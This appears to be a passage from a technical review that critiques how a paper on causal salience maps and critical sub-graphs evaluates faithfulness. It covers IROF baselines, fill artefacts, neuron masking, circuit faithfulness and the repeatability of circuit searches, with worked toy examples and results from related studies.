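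Resolution could also affect IROF, but it is hard to say in which direction. With 300 segments, the number Rieger and Hansen used, about six segments fit into one cell of a 7 × 7 map, so the map can barely rank them against each other. Yet in their tests Grad-CAM, which also uses the last convolutional layer, had the highest score on four of the five ImageNet networks. But Gevaert and colleagues, using about 100 segments on ImageNet, found that DeepSHAP, a method with fine-grained maps, did much better on IROF than Grad-CAM.

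### What a removal score needs for comparison

An IROF score means little without a baseline, because removing regions in any order eventually destroys the prediction. Rieger and Hansen included two baselines that ignore the network: a random order and an edge detector. The table shows their scores (out of 100) for three ImageNet networks and for Xception, which they trained to classify skin diseases.

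| Map | Inception | ResNet50 | VGG19 | Xception on skin diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 60.3 | 65.5 | 68.4 | 19.2 |
| Edge detector | 71.5 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 30.3 |
| Input gradient | 76.2 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 25.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 29.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 35.2 |

On ResNet50, the gradient scored only 0.6 points higher than the edge detector, and on skin diseases the edge detector scored higher than both gradient methods. Edges tend to lie on the objects that matter, so a map can do fairly well on IROF without any information about the network. Ahmad and colleagues report neither baseline. Their finding that all methods are comparable on ImageNet could mean that all of them are faithful, or that most of each score comes from something an edge detector could also find.

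More recently, *endoExplain* (2026) tested five variants of CAM on a classifier for colonoscopy images. On 172 images with high scores, deleting the regions marked by the maps lowered the logit by an average of 0.518 to 1.687, depending on the method, while deleting random regions lowered it by 1.906. Without the random control, all five methods would have seemed to work. On the full set of 1,000 images, deleting the marked regions lowered the average logit for only one of the five methods, by 0.321, compared with 0.562 for random deletion.

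### Problems with filling in the gaps

A network can't process an image with a hole in it, so a removal test has to fill the gap, which produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Gevaert and colleagues warn that the fill can introduce sharp artificial edges, which may cause the network to give arbitrary outputs. Part of a drop in the class probability may therefore come from the fill rather than from the loss of the original content. They add that nobody knows exactly how much this affects the scores.

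The fill can also leave information in the image. Rao and colleagues note that a blanked-out patch may still influence the decision through its shape and location. For example, a black patch that exactly covers a dog still shows the dog's outline.

The choice of fill can change a test's result. On forty images, Rieger and Hansen tested whether IROF could distinguish the input gradient from a random order. With the dataset's average colour as the fill, the p-value was 0.0000036. With black, it was 0.12, which is not significant. They write that every p-value was below 0.05, but their table contradicts this. In a test on ResNet101 that removed single pixels, Grad-CAM did significantly better than random with the average colour and slightly worse than random with black.

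Gevaert and colleagues found a milder effect when they compared fills on ImageNet. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two versions of a test order the results identically and 0 means their orders are unrelated. For IROF, the correlation was 0.92 between a constant colour and a blur, 0.79 between a constant colour and random values, and 0.76 between a blur and random values. For insertion, a test that adds regions to a blank image, one of these correlations fell to 0.54. They concluded that different fills give largely redundant information and advised choosing a suitable one in advance. But at a correlation of 0.79, two methods with similar scores could easily swap ranks, and all of Ahmad and colleagues' scores on ImageNet were similar.

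Segmentation has received less attention. Rieger and Hansen got similar results with a second segmentation algorithm in preliminary experiments, but they say that confirming this would take a more thorough study. They also chose the 300 segments ad hoc.

Several repairs exist:

- **Removing less.** In their deletion test, Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, so the images stay closer to real ones.
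- **Using several fills.** *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages each score over black, the mean colour and a blur. This reduces the dependence on any one fill but keeps whatever faults the three share.
- **Blending the fill into the image.** *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes ROAD, which fills a region using its surroundings plus a little noise. ROAD also removes pixels in both directions, from most to least relevant and the reverse.
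- **Retraining.** In a procedure called ROAR, Hooker and others delete the highest-ranked pixels from the whole training set and train the network again, so that filled-in images are no longer unfamiliar.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that applying it to the methods in their study would take 241 days on eight graphics cards. Gevaert and colleagues also object that retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use parts of the image that the original ignored. ROAR therefore shows where the data contain useful information, which doesn't tell a developer debugging the original network what that network uses.

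Rao and colleagues avoid filling. They arrange four images in a square, pass each one through the convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classifier. This has the same effect as setting the weights between a classifier and the other three images to zero, so those images cannot affect its output and any salience on them must be wrong. In most of their tests, two of the four images belong to the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything typical of the class. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a second butterfly that had no connection to the output.

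This test can detect only one kind of mistake, because it doesn't show which parts of the connected image mattered. It would still be useful for Ahmad and colleagues' maps, because equation 3 ignores the later layers, so a critical channel that responds to butterflies would presumably highlight both.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' check randomises the network's weights from the top layer down, so it doesn't need a fill for removed image regions either. Ahmad and colleagues cite no result from this check and don't explain why they left it out.

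The method would need two versions of the weight-randomisation check. The first keeps the list of critical nodes fixed while the weights change. Equation 3 uses no weights above the child, so randomising all three of LeNet's fully connected layers would reduce the network to guessing but leave the conv2 maps unchanged. The maps would change only once the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

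In the second version, the search runs again after each change. Changes in the upper layers can then affect the map, but only if the search selects different channels. The difference between the two maps would show how much the causal selection contributes, which no other test in the paper measures. The comparison would also be quick to run on a network as small as LeNet.

A map can pass this check and still be unfaithful. Gevaert and colleagues left the check out of their benchmark because it gives a pass or a fail instead of measuring quality. But a method with a good IROF score still needs this check. Guided backpropagation failed it in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, yet had an IROF score of 33.0 on Rieger and Hansen's skin disease network, ahead of the input gradient, which had passed the check.

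### Do faithfulness metrics agree?

Ahmad and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their maps with only one metric, and another might have given a different result. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight image datasets and found low correlations between most metrics. The results also depended on the dataset. By most metrics, DeepSHAP did better than a simpler method, DeepLIFT, on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images, but by almost all metrics it did worse on most MNIST images. A good score for LeNet on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will also score well for ResNet50V2 on ImageNet.

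Studies from 2026 find that some metrics agree well and others don't.

- *DocXEval* (2026) compares metrics on models that read documents. Five of them correlated strongly, including AOPC, which measures the area over a removal curve much as IROF does. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated with the others at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two more showed no correlation with the rest, and the study found them unreliable in other ways too.
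- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a simple predictor from an explanation and tests it on new data. Its rankings correlated at 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and at 0.433 with infidelity, two established metrics, when all three judged the same model and data.
- In *endoExplain*, the map that overlapped most with the lesions raised the logit by 0.192 on average when the researchers deleted the regions it marked. Overlap is mainly a test of plausibility, so this disagreement is less surprising.

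*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that researchers should use several different metrics and report where they disagree.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One, sufficiency, keeps only the selected regions and counts a small fall in the class probability as good. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those regions and counts a large fall as good.

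Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 for a blank image. Showing either ear, A or B, adds 0.6, but showing both adds no more than showing one. The whiskers, C, add 0.2, so the full image gets 0.9. One explanation selects ear A and another selects the whiskers.

| Selected region | Probability with only this region | Fall (sufficiency) | Probability without this region | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
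|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency scores the ear above the whiskers, and comprehensiveness does the reverse. Both results are correct, since the ear alone is nearly enough for the prediction but the network can also make the prediction without it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" does not determine such choices, which must depend on the purpose of the explanation. Someone debugging a network might need both results, because removing ear A would not stop the network from relying on ears.

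IROF and comprehensiveness both remove regions, but they favour different maps here. IROF gives a higher score to a map that ranks the ears first and the whiskers last, because it keeps removing regions until both ears are gone. The relative probabilities for that map are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0.11, and the score is 0.37. For a map that ranks the whiskers first, they are 1, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.11, and the score is 0.30.

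## Testing the sub-graphs by masking neurons

IROF tests a map by hiding parts of the image. Ahmad and colleagues also test their sub-graphs by masking nodes, which means setting them to zero while the network runs. They mask critical nodes to show that a class depends on them, and harmful nodes to improve accuracy on a class the network often gets wrong.

### Masking the critical nodes

The first test uses four ImageNet networks and ten classes. For each class, Ahmad and colleagues rank the weights and filters in each sub-graph by treatment effect and use this ranking to pick the top critical nodes in every layer. They mask a growing share of these nodes, up to 50%, and measure accuracy on test images of the class. In all four networks, average accuracy falls steeply before the share reaches 20%, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Masking 50% of the critical nodes switches off at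 most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average.

By the same figures, the critical nodes together make up at most about 7.6% of a network, and the first 20% of them about 1.5%. Ahmad and colleagues take these small percentages as a sign of how much the nodes matter, and count the test as another measure of faithfulness. The search for critical nodes did not use the test images, so the nodes' effects carry over to new images.

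The search picked these nodes because removing each one lowered the class logit, so it would be surprising if removing many of them together did not. In the last hidden layer, the individual drops add up. The ranking also uses treatment effects, not salience scores, so the test checks the search, and its result would be the same if equation 3 were a different formula.

### Comparing with other nodes

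Ahmad and colleagues report no comparison with masking the same number of random nodes or highly active nodes. Masking only 1.5% of a network can still do damage, because the nodes come from every layer and damage in one layer passes on to the next. Kwon and colleagues' random removals and Rajaram and colleagues' removals of highly active neurons both did some damage.

In some tests, removing random nodes does nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones, which makes the result for the chosen ones much less impressive. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) replaces a vision transformer's activations with more interpretable features and picks the top features in each layer as a circuit. Removing the best circuits destroyed 99.6% to 99.8% of the class score (the class logit minus the average logit), depending on the network. Removing random features destroyed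 78% to 90%. These figures average over circuits of many sizes, so they include some large removals.

A comparison with active nodes can shrink a result even more. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text and often makes a stop sign red when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, and varied only how they chose the companions. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 240 images per row.

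| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's choice gains 46 percentage points over no intervention and 5.4 points over the features most often active together with the red one. The 5.4-point difference is not statistically significant, although the graph's choice destroys the object less often. The masking test of Ahmad and colleagues has only the equivalent of the first and last rows.

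They also don't report how masking affects other classes. LeNet's sub-graphs for 3 and 8 contain the same three of the six conv1 channels, and masking these would probably lower accuracy on every digit. Measuring accuracy only on threes therefore can't distinguish nodes used specifically for the digit 3 from nodes used for all ten digits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run the random comparison. The researchers found 75 circuits in language models and compared each with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. A circuit no better than random would do that about once in 101 tries. The random connections didn't have to form unbroken routes through the model, so they were easy to outperform. For the ImageNet networks, a fairer comparison would draw the same number of nodes from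 each layer as the sub-graph has.

### Repairing a class by masking harmful nodes

To test repair, Ahmad and colleagues either set harmful nodes to zero or cut their connections to the critical nodes in the next layer. They use LeNet with all ten digits and the four ImageNet networks with ten animal classes. They report that this improves accuracy on the class and corrects wrong predictions without retraining.

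The experiments mask up to 1% of the harmful nodes, according to the chart labels. This can't be right for LeNet, where 1% of all 226 nodes is only about two nodes. The percentages may refer to single weights instead of nodes, or the axis may run from 0 to 100%. Readers can't tell how many nodes a repair requires masking.

A bigger problem is that they report accuracy only on the repaired class. A network that labels every image "cat" has perfect accuracy on cats. Suppose a network labels an image "cat" whenever its cat logit is higher than its dog logit. A harmful node has a weight of −1 to the cat output, so cutting that connection increases the cat logit's lead by the node's activation. The table compares a node whose activation is 1 on every image with one whose activation is 1 on cats and 0 on dogs.

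| | Cat's lead on five cat images | Cat's lead on five dog images | Cats right | Dogs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 3, 2, 1, 0.6, −0.6 | −3, −2, −1.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Without the node that fires on every image | 4, 3, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | −2, −1, −0.5, 0.6, 1.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Without the node that fires only on cats | 4, 3, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | −3, −2, −1.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

Both repairs raise accuracy on cats from 80% to 100%. The first only biases the network towards "cat", so the network classifies one more cat correctly but one fewer dog, and its total stays at eight correct images. The second makes the network better at distinguishing cats from dogs and raises the total to nine.

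In the last hidden layer, accuracy on the repaired class can't fall, even if the network gets worse overall. If activations are never negative, harmful nodes there have negative weights to the class, so cutting those connections never lowers the class logit, and it doesn't affect the other logits. (There is no such guarantee for deeper nodes, or when the whole node is set to zero, because the other logits change too.)

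The masking test has the same flaw in reverse. Subtracting a large constant from the goose logit would reduce accuracy on geese to zero, even though the network could still distinguish geese from other birds.

One solution is to use a measure that ignores constant shifts, such as the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the fraction of cat-dog image pairs in which the cat image has the higher lead. In the example, it is 23/25 before the repair, 23/25 after the first repair and 25/25 after the second.

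*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports repairing a network that relied on misleading cues. For example, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the network had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for the class. For seven classes with a known problem like this, the researchers looked at the circuit for one image, identified the misleading feature by hand and removed it. The average AUC for telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The rise in AUC is much better evidence of a repair than accuracy on one class, because a bias towards "freight car" would not have raised the AUC.

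### Necessity and sufficiency

A sub-graph is necessary if the network fails without it, and sufficient if it can perform the task with everything else masked. Masking critical nodes tests only necessity. A sufficiency test of LeNet's sub-graph for the digit 3 would keep its 32 critical nodes and mask the other 194, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report such a test.

The usual measure of sufficiency is circuit faithfulness:

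F = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

m is an output such as the class logit, C is the sub-graph running alone, "full" is the whole network and "empty" is the network with every node masked. On the first cat image, the toy network's cat logit is 5 with the full network, 3 with only node A and 0 with no hidden nodes, so A's faithfulness is (3 − 0) / (5 − 0) = 0.6.

Completeness applies the same formula to what remains after removing the sub-graph. Without A, the cat logit is 2, so the completeness is 0.4. Lower is better, despite the name, because a low value means little of the behavior survives the removal. Researchers therefore often report 1 minus completeness, which is 0.6 here.

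The two measures agree in this example because the logit is a sum of separate responses, but they can differ widely in a deeper network. The table shows results from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* for one vision transformer and 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 minus completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| Neurons from a basic search | 23.0% | 95.2% |
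| Neurons from the full method | 61.4% | 94.2% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% |
| Features from a basic search | 64.9% | 94.2% |
| Features chosen by their links to selected features | 74.2% | 93.4% |
| Features from the full method | 94.1% | 99.6% |

The network did much worse without the neurons that the basic search found, but on their own those neurons did slightly worse than random ones. The selected neurons would probably have done well in a test like that of Ahmad and colleagues, which measures only what happens when nodes are missing.

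The table also offers some indirect support for their search. The basic method ranks a feature by its effect through all later nodes. The next version counts only the effect through features already selected in the layer above, much as Algorithm 1 cuts only a parent's connections to its targets. This change raised faithfulness by 9.3 percentage points here, but by only 1.5 points in CLIP. The full method gains more by also correcting noisy gradients, but Algorithm 1 doesn't use gradients.

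### Three problems with the faithfulness formula

Circuit faithfulness can exceed 1. In the earlier example with three channels, the responses were 4, 1 and −3, which add up to 2. The two critical channels alone give 5, so their faithfulness is 2.5. The sub-graphs of Ahmad and colleagues leave out harmful nodes by design, so their faithfulness would often exceed 1 too.

The vision transformer study caps the value at 1, so an overshoot gets a perfect score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead uses unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, which is 1.5 for the three channels and correctly counts the overshoot as an error.

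The formula can also give misleadingly large values when the denominator is close to zero. Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits in GPT-2 Small could choose between singular and plural verbs. For one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. Across prompts, the worst values tended to occur where the full model's own effect was smallest. The plain difference between circuit and model showed the opposite pattern, so the ratio overstated how badly these circuits failed. For a class of photographs, a few images that the network barely recognises could dominate the average, so it would be sensible to report the plain difference too.

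The result also depends on what replaces the masked nodes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the signals outside a circuit with those from a scrambled prompt, circuits in their four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When they used average signals instead, accuracy across all five models ranged from 0.14 to 0.68. When they used zeros, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. LeNet might likewise fail with 194 of its 226 nodes set to zero only because the other 32 never receive such inputs in normal use. Replacing the 194 with their average activations over all ten digits would be a gentler test.

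### Testing individual links

Faithfulness and completeness measure only the output, so a sub-graph can score well on both even if some of its connections are wrong. The vision transformer study therefore removes the selected features of one layer and measures how much the activations of the selected features in later layers fall. The average fall was 54.5% for the full method and 35.6% for random circuits. This test removes all of a layer's selected features at once, so it can't check individual connections. It requires non-negative activations, so it would also work on a ReLU network such as ResNet18.

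Mazur and colleagues took 86 attribution graphs from FLUX.1[schnell] and chose the 30 most influential features in each. They removed these features from the original model one at a time and recorded the change in the other 29, which gives 870 pairs per graph. For each pair, they compared the measured change with the influence predicted by adding up all the graph's paths between the two features.

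The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, with individual graphs between 0.32 and 0.90. The test is informative because it uses the original model, whereas the simplified model used to build the graphs would match them by construction. But Mazur and colleagues compared absolute values, so the test can't detect a link with the wrong sign. The graphs also came from their own case studies, not an independent sample.

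Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a test of whole nodes can hide missing links. They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a sequence of words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model had to supply the next word. They found circuits with words from four frequency ranges and from a mixed control set, and repeated each search three times. They then evaluated the connections common to all five sets of words in two ways:

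- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections.
- Source-level evaluation keeps every connection that leaves a node with at least one selected connection.

Across the five models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. In the largest model, source-level accuracy was 0.85 higher than edge-level accuracy. An incomplete circuit looked almost perfect in the source-level test because connections outside the circuit accounted for much of the accuracy.

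In LeNet, the two evaluations would give the same logit for the digit 3. Algorithm 1 cuts a parent's connections to all its targets together, so the sub-graph contains every connection between critical nodes in adjacent layers. The extra connections in a source-level test lead only to masked nodes or to the outputs for other digits.

The search never tests connections one at a time, but doing so would be feasible. The sub-graph for 3 has 205 connections from conv1 to the output, counting all the weights between one channel and one node as a single connection. Cutting each in turn would take about 21 seconds at LeNet's reported speed.

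### Repeating the search

A sub-graph is hard to treat as the network's mechanism if the search finds a different one every time. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a sub-graph with each sample, and measured the overlap between all six pairs of sub-graphs. Ranking connections by conductance gave overlaps at least as high as those from the standard method, which uses integrated gradients. A better scoring method can therefore make the result more repeatable.

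Even with better scoring, prompts with different sentence patterns used different circuits for the same grammatical task. In GPT-2 Small, the patterns formed two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Photographs of one class might also depend on different channels. For example, if the channels for a goose in flight differ from those for a goose on water, a single list for "goose" could miss a channel that matters for only one of them.

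Different circuits can also perform the same task. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats with words from the same frequency range. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another repeat's test data averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own test data. The overlap between circuits was 0.366 for different frequency ranges and only 0.385 within the same range, so the low overlap between ranges is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

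To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. They confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

The overlap of 0.30 between LeNet's sub-graphs for 3 and 8 needs the same comparison. MNIST has about a thousand test images of each digit, so it would be easy to find four sub-graphs for 3 from separate sets of 100 images, with each sub-graph taking 23 seconds. If those also overlap by only about 0.3, the difference between the sub-graphs for 3 and 8 is only weak evidence that they depend on the digit.

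### Testing the salience scores

Most of these tests evaluate the sub-graph, and a good sub-graph doesn't guarantee good salience scores. The simplest test of a link, which removes the connection and measures the change in the child's pre-activation, would be useless here. Removing the connection subtracts exactly the parent's response, so the prediction would match the measurement in any network, even an untrained one.

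A more informative test would compare a node's salience score with how much the class logit falls when that node is masked. On the first cat image, masking A lowers the cat logit by 3 and masking B lowers it by 2, so A should score higher. It does when only the first pixel is a parent (A scores 2 and B scores 1), but not when both pixels are parents (A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5).

Two nodes are too few to show whether choosing critical parents improves the scores, but repeating the comparison across the 84 nodes of LeNet's last hidden layer would show this. The test would need three versions of the score, one using the critical parents, one using the same number of randomly chosen parents, and one using all the parents. All three might do poorly, because equation 3 ignores the weight from the node to the class.

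For channels, the test could mask individual positions instead of whole nodes. Each map in ResNet18's last convolutional layer has 49 positions. Researchers could mask the positions with the highest salience scores and compare the fall in the class logit with the fall from masking the same number of random or highly active positions. This would test the map without filling in any part of the image, although setting positions to zero could still create activations that the network never normally produces.
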